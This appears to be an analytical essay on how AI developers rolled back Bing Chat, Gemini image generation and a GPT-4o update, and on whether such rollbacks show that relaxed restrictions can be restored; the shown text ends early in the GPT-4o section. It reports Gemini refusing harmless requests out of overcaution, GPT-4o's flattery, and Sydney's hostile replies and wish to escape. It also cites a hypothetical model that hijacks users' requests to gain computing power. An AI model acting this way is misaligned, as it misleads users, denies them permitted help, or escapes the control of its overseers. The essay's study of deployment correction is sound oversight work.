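# Rapid rollbacks of deployed AI models and what they show about restoring restrictions

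## What counts as restoring a restriction on an AI model

A rollback replaces the deployed version of a program or its settings with an earlier one. Companies with public AI chatbots have used rollbacks, and other quick repairs also called rollbacks, several times since 2023. In February 2023, Microsoft capped the length of conversations with Bing Chat, its search engine's chatbot, after long sessions produced strange and rude replies. In February 2024, Google paused the Gemini app's generation of pictures of people because some were inaccurate or offensive. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that had made the model flatter users.

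A restriction is any limit a developer puts on what a model will do, who may use it or how much they may use it. In these episodes, all three companies were repairing something they had not meant to happen. A developer that loosens a restriction on purpose, and still wants it loose, is in a different position, and it is not obvious that the speed of these repairs is relevant to that case. This weakens the argument that loosening a restriction is fairly safe because developers can reverse a model's behaviour within days and so can always put the restriction back.

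### The parts of a hosted chatbot

A developer can change a hosted model after release because it runs on servers the developer controls. Several separate parts produce the behaviour that users see, and some are much quicker to change than others.

The trained model itself is the slowest to change. A developer first trains a base model on a large amount of text, then shapes its manner, refusals and helpfulness in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company fine-tunes the base model on examples of ideal answers. Then it gives the model prompts, scores the answers with a set of reward signals (such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users) and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No single setting controls flattery or caution, because these traits depend on the mix of signals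 and their weights. To change one properly, the developer trains the model again and repeats the checks: automated evaluations, hands-on testing by staff, and an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of other users. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in a little under a year, or about one every ten weeks.

The system prompt is much easier to change. It consists of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the user's first message. The programmer Simon Willison posted a comparison of GPT-4o's system prompts from before and after the problems of April 2025, and the earlier one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone. A developer can rewrite a sentence like that in minutes. OpenAI concluded on a Sunday that its update was causing problems and released a new system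 prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the whole model, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Even that was quick only because the previous version still existed and had already been trained and tested.

Many hosted models also run behind classifiers, smaller models that check requests or answers and can block them. A developer can make an existing classifier stricter much as it would change any other setting, but a classifier for a new kind of harm needs its own examples and training.

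Usage caps and feature switches are part of the ordinary software around the model. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a Bing Chat cap of five exchanges per session and 50 per day, which took effect the same day. Gemini's picture feature ran on a separate model called Imagen 2, and Google could turn off pictures of people without retraining anything. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, stressed that the Gemini app is a separate product from the company's underlying models.

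Quick restrictions also block acceptable uses, though. A cap of five exchanges ends every longer conversation, including the sensible ones, and turning off the generation of pictures of people blocks every request for one. More precise fixes usually take longer. Google promised significant improvement and extensive testing before bringing back pictures of people, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced work on core training techniques in addition to the rollback.

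### Three operations with one name

OpenAI's reversal was a strict rollback because it returned users to the baseline, the version of GPT-4o they had been using a few days before.

Microsoft added a new restriction when it capped the number of exchanges in Bing Chat, which had launched with no such limit, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Google switched off a feature that its app had not had three weeks earlier. This arguably returned the app to its earlier state, but it did not restore a limit on the feature, because the feature did not exist then.

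A strict rollback helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy of how developers can control models after release. It notes that a developer may have to withdraw older versions too when it cannot tell whether reverting would solve the problem. In one of the study's hypothetical scenarios, a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power for itself. The company shuts the model down and refuses to replace it with any earlier model until it knows whether the earlier ones could do the same.

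### Faults and deliberate relaxations

Raghavan wrote that the Gemini results were not what Google had intended. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the same point about GPT-4o to Fortune (2025). He said that the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them against the facts or their interests. Both companies could undo the change without giving up any of their goals.

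The line is a bit less clear than this suggests. OpenAI had deliberately added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the people in its A/B test seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI says it did not want the result, so I would still call it a fault.

When a company deliberately relaxes a restriction, someone has asked for the change and someone has approved it, and customers may have built on it by the time problems appear. *Deployment corrections* includes a scenario of this kind. After a long period of safe use, and in response to user feedback, Company A raises the number of prompts per hour that its model will accept. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and startups sell them to mainstream customers. Journalists then discover that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government,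 and other agents are found to be stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company's security team restores the old hourly limit for everyone except pre-approved customers in safety-critical work. It spends several months identifying the culprits and adding other safeguards, then lifts the limit again.

The story is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how real companies behave, but it gives a fair idea of what a reversal would involve. O'Brien and colleagues made the reversal easy. The harm is serious and public, a plan for this situation already exists, and nobody inside the company argues for keeping the higher limit. Even so, the old limit returns for only a few months.

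### Four tests of restoration

Restoring a restriction means bringing back one that was in force before, so that it holds in practice and lasts. This definition raises four questions.

1. Was there an earlier restriction? Bing Chat had no limit on exchanges, so Microsoft's cap fails here, however well it worked.
2. Did that restriction return? A substitute may do the job just as well, but it is evidence that a developer can devise a new limit, which is a different thing from reinstating one it had dropped.
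3. Does it hold in practice? A rule can be in force on paper and stop nobody. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats the alleged military use of those models as a sign that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are public.
4. Did it last? There is no natural cut-off, but a limit that disappears once public attention moves on was a pause. Microsoft soon raised its cap to six exchanges per session and 60 per day, with a stated intention to go further, as Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* records. It later reached 15 and 150.

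The GPT-4o rollback does better on the first two questions. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, and OpenAI believes that its primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy before the update. But the company's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The rollback gave users back a model that flattered them less, but whether it also restored a restriction depends on how much weight one gives to a written aim that was not enforced before launch.

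### The toolkit, and what deters developers from using it

O'Brien and colleagues focused on catastrophic risks, but their list of "deployment corrections" covers most of what any host can do to a model after release. A developer can restrict users by blocking some of them or admitting only an approved list. It can limit how often people use the model by capping prompts, end users or the applications that run on it. It can restrict capabilities or features by shortening the text the model can take into account, resetting sessions after a set number of exchanges, filtering out answers that look like malware or viral genomes, or trying to train a dangerous skill away. It can also forbid high-stakes uses or cut the model off from outside tools. The last resort is shutdown, which ranges from removing the model from the market to destroying it.

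Developers can combine these. The Company A scenario pairs a frequency limit with an approved list, so emergency services keep their access while everyone else loses some of theirs.

Preparation makes the speed possible. The proposed process has four stages borrowed from cybersecurity (preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery), and developers would set thresholds, choose decision-makers and prepare fallback systems before anything goes wrong. For example, if there is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer calls an emergency meeting and moves everyone except safety-critical customers to the previous generation of the model until it has dealt with the problem. A follow-up paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), also makes corrections depend on thresholds and continuous logging. Some of this preparation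 now exists. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reports that OpenAI says it has formal incident response plans, with escalation thresholds and staff on call. The institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

All of these mechanisms start with an incident that the developer recognises as harm. If the developer chose to relax a restriction and is content with the result, the change will not trigger these mechanisms unless someone wrote down beforehand what would count as relaxing it too far.

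A developer that sees harm from its model still has reasons not to withdraw it. Withdrawal can break the products that customers have built on the model, which damages the developer's reputation. The developer loses income during the outage, and some customers leave for good. It also faces legal trouble if its contracts did not reserve the right to withdraw the model. Competition makes this worse, since a cautious firm takes these losses while a less cautious rival carries on, and open models may soon match the withdrawn capability anyway. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contract clauses, agreed fallbacks and service credits to reduce the losses. They also warn that ordinary uptime guarantees could pressure a company to redeploy a dangerous model.

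Their worry about dependence matters most here. They fear that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once it is built deep into other people's systems. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either. A later example supports the worry, at least on the amount of work involved. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the US Department of Defense was expected to need at least three months to remove Anthropic's Claude models from its systems, partly because operators would have to reconfigure data inputs and re-validate the replacements. This estimate concerned a customer dropping a supplier, but customers would face much the same work if a developer withdrew a version they relied on. Quick reversals of new products are therefore a poor guide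 to reversing a relaxation that has been in place for a year.

### Where a change is out of reach

O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to hosted models and write that the restrictions they discuss are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. Open weights are model files that a developer publishes for download, and each download is a complete working copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do (monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, discontinue the model) and notes that the developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. Whoever holds that copy can remove its safety mechanisms and share the result without the developer's knowledge. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the developer cannot guarantee anyone will adopt it,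 whereas the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone.

Other parties still have some control over how open-weight models are used. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies distribution platforms and the companies that deploy the models, which can check customers and monitor use. O'Brien and colleagues add cloud providers, because most large-scale use of AI runs on their chips. These parties can make misuse harder, but none of them can recall the copies.

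Open-weight models can also weaken a restriction on a hosted model. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in 2025 that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical biological-risk knowledge. After a developer restores a hosted model's safeguards, a user may still be able to get the restricted capability from an open-weight model.

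Customers' private copies raise a similar problem. *Deployment corrections* recommended that developers require partners who hold model weights to comply with any correction. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it in classified networks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also denied having any "kill switch" there. In an earlier filing, the Pentagon had said it feared that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Each side had a legal interest in its account. If Anthropic's account is right, a restored restriction would reach those networks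 only when the Pentagon chose to install it.

A developer can also destroy its own ability to restore a baseline. Decommissioning, as the toolkit describes it, may include deleting the model's data or physically destroying its systems. The developer could then train a new model to behave like the old one, but training is the slowest option, and the new model might not match the old one closely.

### Proposals and rules since 2023

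*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes that Chinese regulators require frontier safety policies. In these policies, a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance and commits to particular safeguards if a model reaches them. The paper fits the policies into the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. For the response phase, it recommends restricting or suspending access to the model. It cites Google's pause of Gemini's image generation as a precedent, though it calls such incidents "comparatively minor".

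The rules that Zhang and colleagues survey mostly concern planning and reporting, and none, as they describe them, requires a developer to reinstate a restriction it chose to loosen. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show compliance with binding law, calls for a safety framework before release and for reports within two days of serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow their own framework and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. China's September 2025 guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and propose a response for each phase.

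The companies' own policies come closer on paper. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting deployment among their usual components. But these are promises that the companies can revise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take that change as a reason to write such requirements into law.

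## Bing Chat's conversation limits

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023, and its odder replies were soon in the news. During a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine and declared its love for him, as Mollman (2023) recounted in Fortune. It also told him that he and his wife did not love each other and had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner, according to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the chatbot's behaviour. Roose came away "deeply unsettled", a phrase Mollman (2023) quoted in an earlier article. Other testers got rude or argumentative replies. Fortune (2023) also reported more ordinary mistakes, such as describing future events in the past tense and getting financial calculations wrong.

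Microsoft's first response was mild. On 15 February, the company reported in its *The new Bing & Edge* series that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. It said that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into a tone its designers did not intend. Microsoft expected most people never to see this. It was considering a tool for clearing the conversation and giving users finer control.

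Two days later, Microsoft imposed a much blunter measure, a cap of five turns per conversation, with a turn being one question and its reply. Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* dates the cap to 17 February, ten days after the launch.

### Why long conversations caused trouble

A language model produces each reply from the text it receives. Microsoft explained that in Bing Chat this text included web search results and recent conversation history. As a conversation went on, earlier questions and the model's own answers made up more of the text.

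Microsoft blamed the model's tendency to reply in the tone of the question and the fact that it could lose track of which question it was answering. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* describes the second problem more precisely, reporting that the model sometimes could not distinguish between its own answers, the search results and the user's questions. The two problems probably made each other worse, because a hostile or amorous reply became part of the input for the next one.

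The cap interrupted this process. After five turns, users had to start a new topic, and the system cleared the earlier text. The underlying model didn't change, so it kept whatever tendency it had to go astray over 15 questions, but users could no longer have conversations that long.

Microsoft justified the five-turn cap by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If a question and its reply count as two messages, which Microsoft did not specify, then 50 messages is 25 turns, or five times the cap. The 1% figure would then leave out conversations of six to 24 turns, which the cap also cut short. Microsoft had set the cap at a third of the length at which it had noticed trouble, so it could raise the limit considerably before conversations reached that length again.

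### Warnings before the launch

Microsoft presented the problem as one that public testing had revealed, writing on 21 February that long and intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing".

But people had complained about similar behaviour months earlier. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed to a thread of 23 November 2022 on Microsoft's community forum, where a user in India described a rude new chat mode in Bing. When a user asked how to give feedback, the chatbot answered, "I am perfect and superior", according to Bloomberg (2023). Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, reported that it told another user she was "irrelevant and doomed". One person on the forum wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied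 did not seem to know what the complaint was about.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

Microsoft said in its defence that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. But Windows Central, citing the Wall Street Journal, later reported that Microsoft had tested OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft initially denied using GPT-4 in those tests and later confirmed it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises a New Yorker investigation. These reports don't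 show that the people complaining in November 2022 were talking to GPT-4, so Microsoft's defence may still be right about that thread.

Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* relays another Wall Street Journal report, which said that OpenAI, the supplier, warned Microsoft before the launch about "inaccurate or bizarre" replies.

The behaviour was unintended, but some people had foreseen it. The missed complaints matter more, because over the following weeks Microsoft judged whether longer conversations had become acceptable, and it had already overlooked this kind of behaviour once.

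### From five turns to thirty

Microsoft raised the cap after four days, on 21 February, to six turns per conversation and 60 per day. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) confirms the date. The company said it raised the cap because many testers wanted longer chats back. Windows Central noted a backlash against the cap on social media. Microsoft said it was still working out how to bring long conversations back responsibly, and it did not claim to have fixed the model.

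The first technical explanation came three days later, when Microsoft raised the daily limit to 100 and stopped counting ordinary searches towards it. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reported that Parakhin had announced a new tagging system and a revised prompt called v96. The tags helped the model keep track of who had said what, which addressed one of the two causes Microsoft had named. Parakhin called v96 a prerequisite for allowing more turns. He also said that it relaxed some constraints, so Microsoft was loosening the chatbot's instructions at about the same time as its conversation limits.

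The limit on each conversation then rose to eight turns, which gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* interpreted as a sign that the tagging worked. On 6 March, the stricter limit of six turns returned by accident. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* quotes Microsoft's Parakhin calling the change a "regression" and apologising for it.

When the limit rose to ten turns on 8 March, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi cited "steady progress with quality of experience" in a tweet that Digital Trends (2023) reproduced. He gave no reason in his tweet about the next rise. Microsoft tried a 20-turn limit over a weekend before adopting it, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reports that Michael Schechter, a Microsoft vice president, thought everything seemed to be working well. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session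 turns* (2023) records the last increase, in June, again without a stated reason.

| Date (2023) | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Reason Microsoft gave | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Long sessions confuse the model | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Users want longer chats | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Planned since 21 February | Neowin |
| Early March | 8 | 100 | Tagging and prompt v96, named in advance | gHacks |
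| By 7 March | 8 | 120 | None | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Progress on quality | Digital Trends |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 | None | Windows Central |
| Late March | 20 | 200 | Weekend trial went well | Tech Newsday |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | None | Neowin |

Of the two limits, only the one per conversation addresses the confusion that Microsoft described, because the system clears the text whenever a new conversation starts. The daily limit mostly controls how much people use the service. gHacks suggested that heavy load on Bing's servers might explain why the daily limit stayed at 100 when the limit per conversation rose to eight.

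By September 2023, the limit of 30 had more or less lost its original purpose. According to Search Engine Roundtable (2023), Parakhin wrote that "nobody hits 30" and said the limit served mainly to slow down bots and secondarily to remind users to start a new conversation. In November, Microsoft renamed the product Copilot in Bing.

The limits began as an emergency measure, but Microsoft lifted them at different times for different users, and by July 2024 they separated a free product from a paid one. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024) reported that Microsoft dropped the daily limit for free users in January 2024, though it still watched for automated scraping. In April, Microsoft (2024) removed both limits for businesses that paid for Copilot for Microsoft 365. A July 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Features in Copilot* still listed limits of 30 turns per conversation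 and 300 chats per day for work accounts without that licence.

It is unclear when the 30-turn limit ended for free users. About two years after the launch, Microsoft's *Announcing Free, Unlimited Access to Think Deeper and Voice* invited all Copilot users to have "an extended conversation" by voice, so by then the company was promoting the long conversations it had once restricted.

### A temporary brake or a restriction worn down

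The cap is a poor example of restoration. It fails the first two of the four tests because there was no earlier limit to bring back. It held in practice from the start, but the limit per conversation doubled in 19 days and quadrupled in about five weeks.

Bing Chat originally had no conversation limits, so if anything was restored in this case, it was the freedom to have long conversations. Users asked for the "return" of longer chats, and Microsoft promised to bring them back.

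Whether the loosening counts against Microsoft depends on why it happened. On the more favourable reading, the cap was a temporary measure that Microsoft relaxed as the model improved. The company said on the day it imposed the cap that it would explore raising it. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, described the release as incremental, with new safeguards added as early users revealed problems. The order of events also fits this reading fairly well. Microsoft raised the limit per conversation above six only after announcing the tagging system, and raised it to 15, the length at which the trouble had first appeared, only about a month after the cap began. Digital Trends, which had been critical of the launch, later judged that Bing Chat was in a much better place than in February.

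The other reading is that Microsoft loosened the restriction because users demanded it. Microsoft first raised the cap after only four days, before announcing any fix, and gave users' wishes as its reason. It also had good commercial reasons to listen. A cap of five turns made the chatbot nearly useless for coding, as Tech Newsday pointed out, and Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* credited the chatbot with much of Bing's recent growth to 100 million daily users. On this reading, Microsoft would have made the increases even without the "progress on quality" it cited.

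The early rise supports this second reading less strongly than it first appears to, because a limit of six turns instead of five was still far below 15. The increases to 15 and 20 turns were the risky ones, and Microsoft justified them least. It gave no reason for one and cited only a good weekend for the other. Its announcements in this period included no figures on how often the chatbot turned hostile before or after the changes. In release notes from around the start of March, Microsoft claimed that replies were less likely to seem "defensive or adversarial", but it gave no measurements there either.

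Both readings could be partly true. Demand could explain why Microsoft was in a hurry, and the tagging system could explain why it felt able to go ahead. The order of events slightly favours the temporary brake reading but doesn't settle the question.

The most useful evidence would be the rate of hostile or confused replies at each turn of a conversation, measured before and after Microsoft introduced the tags and prompt v96. If replies at the sixteenth turn were about as bad in late March as in early February, the model had not improved in long conversations, and demand is the better explanation. If the rate had fallen sharply, the cap had served its purpose. A lack of alarming news stories can't replace this measurement, because testers may have lost interest in provoking the chatbot.

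Knowing how Microsoft made each decision would also help. A standard written down before an increase, such as a maximum rate of bad replies, would support the idea of a brake, especially if Microsoft had ever delayed an increase because the chatbot failed to meet the standard. A schedule of increases with no such condition would be evidence against it. Microsoft probably had at least some of the data needed to apply such a standard, since it was tracking conversations closely enough to publish the 1% figure on the day it introduced the cap.

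## Gemini's pause on pictures of people

A year after Microsoft capped Bing Chat, Google reacted even faster to a public embarrassment. Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard on 1 February 2024 and renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. The feature was free and worked in English in most countries, according to Google's *Bard's latest updates*.

*Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that on Wednesday 21 February, social media users began sharing Gemini's pictures of America's Founding Fathers as people of colour. Other pictures showed racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. The technology newsletter Stratechery noted that the chatbot seemed to refuse every request for pictures of white men. Google admitted on X the same day that the feature was "missing the mark". On Thursday morning it announced that it was pausing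 all pictures of people.

### The two faults

Raghavan explained the next day that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning also varied the people when the request already determined who should appear, such as a request for German soldiers of the 1930s.

The other fault Raghavan described was that the model had over time become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. A user who asks for a white veterinarian with a dog, or a Black teacher in a classroom, should get that picture. He did not say what had made the model so cautious.

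Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* gives a more specific mechanism. The chatbot rewrote users' requests to add diversity to the pictures, as OpenAI's ChatGPT had done with its image model DALL-E 3. This makes some sense, because a chatbot rarely has information about who is using it and image models tend to reproduce the stereotypes in their training data. Platformer also blames the rewriting for the refusals, whereas Raghavan treats them as a separate problem. Google knows its own system better, but its post doesn't mention rewriting, so it is hard to tell whether one mechanism caused both faults.

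On either account, Google had applied its safeguards too widely. Bing Chat had produced unwanted output, but part of Gemini's problem was that it failed to produce pictures Google wanted, so the repair involved narrowing the safeguards. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said Google would keep varying the people shown in response to open-ended requests and would adjust the tuning for historical ones.

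The pause removed a capability while Google worked on that repair. It shows that a developer can withdraw a public feature about a day after complaints surge. But Google had not loosened a safeguard beforehand, so the episode does not show how quickly a company could restore one it had chosen to relax.

### The return with Imagen 3

Google promised on the day of the pause to release an improved version "soon". Google's *New in Gemini* announced 188 days later, on 28 August 2024, that pictures of people would return over the following days with Imagen 3, a newer image model, starting with an early access version in English for paying subscribers. Google said it had made technical improvements, written clearer product principles, and improved its evaluation sets and its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It gave no figures for how often either fault still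 occurred.

Free users waited longer. Imagen 3 reached their accounts on 9 October, but they still could not generate images of people (9to5Google, 2024). Google opened document uploads to everyone on 20 February 2025 (*Release updates*, 2025), and a week later Li found, in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, that some free accounts could generate people again. Free users had therefore had the feature for three weeks before losing it for about a year.

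Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, had told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work. He thought Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it properly before the launch. The amount of work would explain much of the difference in speed between the pause and the repair. Google could switch off pictures of people with one decision, but to repair the feature it had to separate requests where variety is welcome from requests where it falsifies history, and then test the result on many kinds of prompt.

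The six-month pause is a poor measure of how long the repair took. Google tied the feature's return to Imagen 3, which it had unveiled only in May, and it may have had a fix for the old model earlier. Starting with subscribers limited the damage if something went wrong again, but it also gave people a reason to pay.

### What happened to the relaunch limits

Google attached three bans to the relaunch. Gemini would not produce photorealistic, identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

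Some of these bans predated the pause. At the February launch, Google already had filters meant to prevent images of named people, as well as guardrails against violent and sexually explicit content. Versions of these limits returned with the feature. This is the closest the case comes to restoring restrictions, but it isn't very close, because Google had never chosen to loosen them in the meantime.

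The ban on pictures of identifiable people held for a while. After the October rollout, Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini can finally make images again* noted that even paying users couldn't get pictures of real people. About a year after the relaunch, Digital Camera World found that Gemini refused a written request for a picture of Donald Trump but produced a recognisable one from an uploaded portrait.

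By November 2025 Google was advertising a capability close to what it had banned. In *Introducing Nano Banana Pro*, it promised that its new image model would preserve the resemblance of up to five people across a composition. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, then tested the model through Gemini. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) reports that NewsGuard's analysts wrote prompts based on 30 false claims and got a convincing image for every one at the first attempt. The model depicted public figures in all nine cases where the prompt involved them. One image showed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, at an official podium making an announcement he had never made.

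Nine prompts is a small sample, but a ban on pictures of identifiable people should block requests like these. NewsGuard also found no public policy against such pictures. Google asked to see the images but did not comment on them.

Google went further in April 2026 with a feature that uses a person's Google Photos library to make pictures, including realistic ones, of the user, family and friends (Kumari, *Google integrates Gemini's Personal Intelligence with Nano Banana imaging*). The feature was first available to some paying subscribers in the United States, and Google opened it to free users there in June (Constantin, 2026, *Google makes Gemini's personalized image generation free for all US users*). On its help page *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, Google suggests that users picture themselves with different hairstyles or in different scenes.

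This part of the loosening was plainly deliberate, because Google built products around it. There is also a reasonable case for it, since a user who wants to see herself with short hair poses little danger to anyone, yet the 2024 ban blocked her along with people faking pictures of politicians. Google could have allowed requests like hers and still blocked the fake pictures of politicians. NewsGuard's results suggest that by December 2025, about 15 months after announcing the ban, Google was not blocking them.

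The ban on depicting minors is harder to trace. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* forbids output that exploits or sexualises children and does not mention ordinary pictures of them. A September 2024 copy, from just after the relaunch, has the same wording on child safety, so the current wording is not evidence of a later relaxation. The reviewer in Android Central's *Easy as pie* assumed that parents could use the Google Photos feature to picture their children as princesses or flying through space, but Google may still block some of these requests.

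Google has been more careful with users under 18. In December 2025 it let those with school accounts generate images, but not edit pictures directly or upload their own, according to Google's *Users of all ages can now generate images in the Gemini app* (2025).

The written guidelines still ban graphic scenes, including gore and pornography, but enforcement is less certain. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) relays a WIRED report that people had used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photos of fully clothed women into revealing pictures, often without the women's consent. A bikini picture may not count as an "excessively" sexual scene, so the rule itself may have been too weak to cover this.

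Google can still add a narrow limit when it has a reason to. In December 2025, Disney sent it a cease-and-desist letter over the use of Disney's copyrighted characters. Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reports that Gemini kept drawing those characters for at least some weeks. About two months after the letter, it refused requests for them but still drew Shrek, whom Disney doesn't own. A list of cartoon characters is probably easier to block than every recognisable face, but Google ran a filter for named people in 2024, so the lack of an effective one for politicians looks more like a choice than a technical obstacle.

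If Google wanted the 2024 ban back, it would have to apply it to different models. Google's *ย้ายข้อมูลจาก Imagen ไปยังโมเดล Gemini Nano Banana*, a Thai-language notice for developers, gives 17 August 2026 as the shutdown date for every Imagen model. Google may have kept copies, but customers would be unlikely to welcome a return to an older, less capable image generator.

### Political pressure

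The complaints of February 2024 were about race as well as accuracy. Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist". House Republicans shared a New York Post cover about the pictures with the caption "Joe Biden's America", and Platformer expected the subject to come up at a congressional hearing. Some critics accused Google of bias against white people, while others thought it had over-corrected for older AI systems that failed to recognise black faces (Landi, 2024, *Google updates AI image generation tools following inaccuracy incident*).

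Platformer also wanted looser guardrails, for reasons that had little to do with race. It complained that ChatGPT had once made a picture of a teddy bear and then refused to show it, and that chatbots avoided many questions about basic sexual health. It warned that very restrictive content policies would provoke a backlash from Republicans in Congress.

Much of the pressure on Google was therefore to restrict less. A request to restore a restriction that a company deliberately relaxed is a request to restrict more, and users who prefer the looser version will probably object. How quickly Google acted in February 2024 is weak evidence of how it would respond to such a request.

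The political explanation has limits. A picture of a Black soldier in Hitler's army is false whatever one thinks of diversity policies, and Quartz reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees the responses were "completely unacceptable". The pause also didn't give the critics what they were asking for, because it left Gemini unable to draw anyone, including white people. Its most obvious benefit to Google was that it stopped the embarrassing pictures.

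Google later acted just as quickly when a feature had too few restrictions. On 30 July 2026 it announced AI image generation in Google Earth, which let users add invented scenes to real satellite and aerial imagery. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* that Google withdrew the feature the next day because some of the pictures appeared to break its policies. Hong (2026) reported in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* that users had made images of a fake nuclear plant in Iran and of refugees near the US border with Mexico.

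This makes it less likely that the quick pause in 2024 depended on the politics of the complaints. But both tools were new, which made them easy to withdraw. The Gemini tool was three weeks old and the Google Earth one was a day old, so few people can have come to rely on either. Google said it would bring the Earth feature back with stronger guardrails, but did not immediately reply when Fortune asked whether it would return.

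## The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an entire update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and went back to an earlier version. OpenAI put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week. The fault was in the model's general manner, so OpenAI couldn't switch off a single feature, as Google could with Gemini's pictures of people. Because OpenAI went back to an earlier version, this case comes closer than Bing Chat or Gemini to showing a developer restore something, though how close depends largely on what that version was like.

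### Six days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company expected users to notice little and published almost nothing about the changes, though Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that it had improved both "intelligence and personality".

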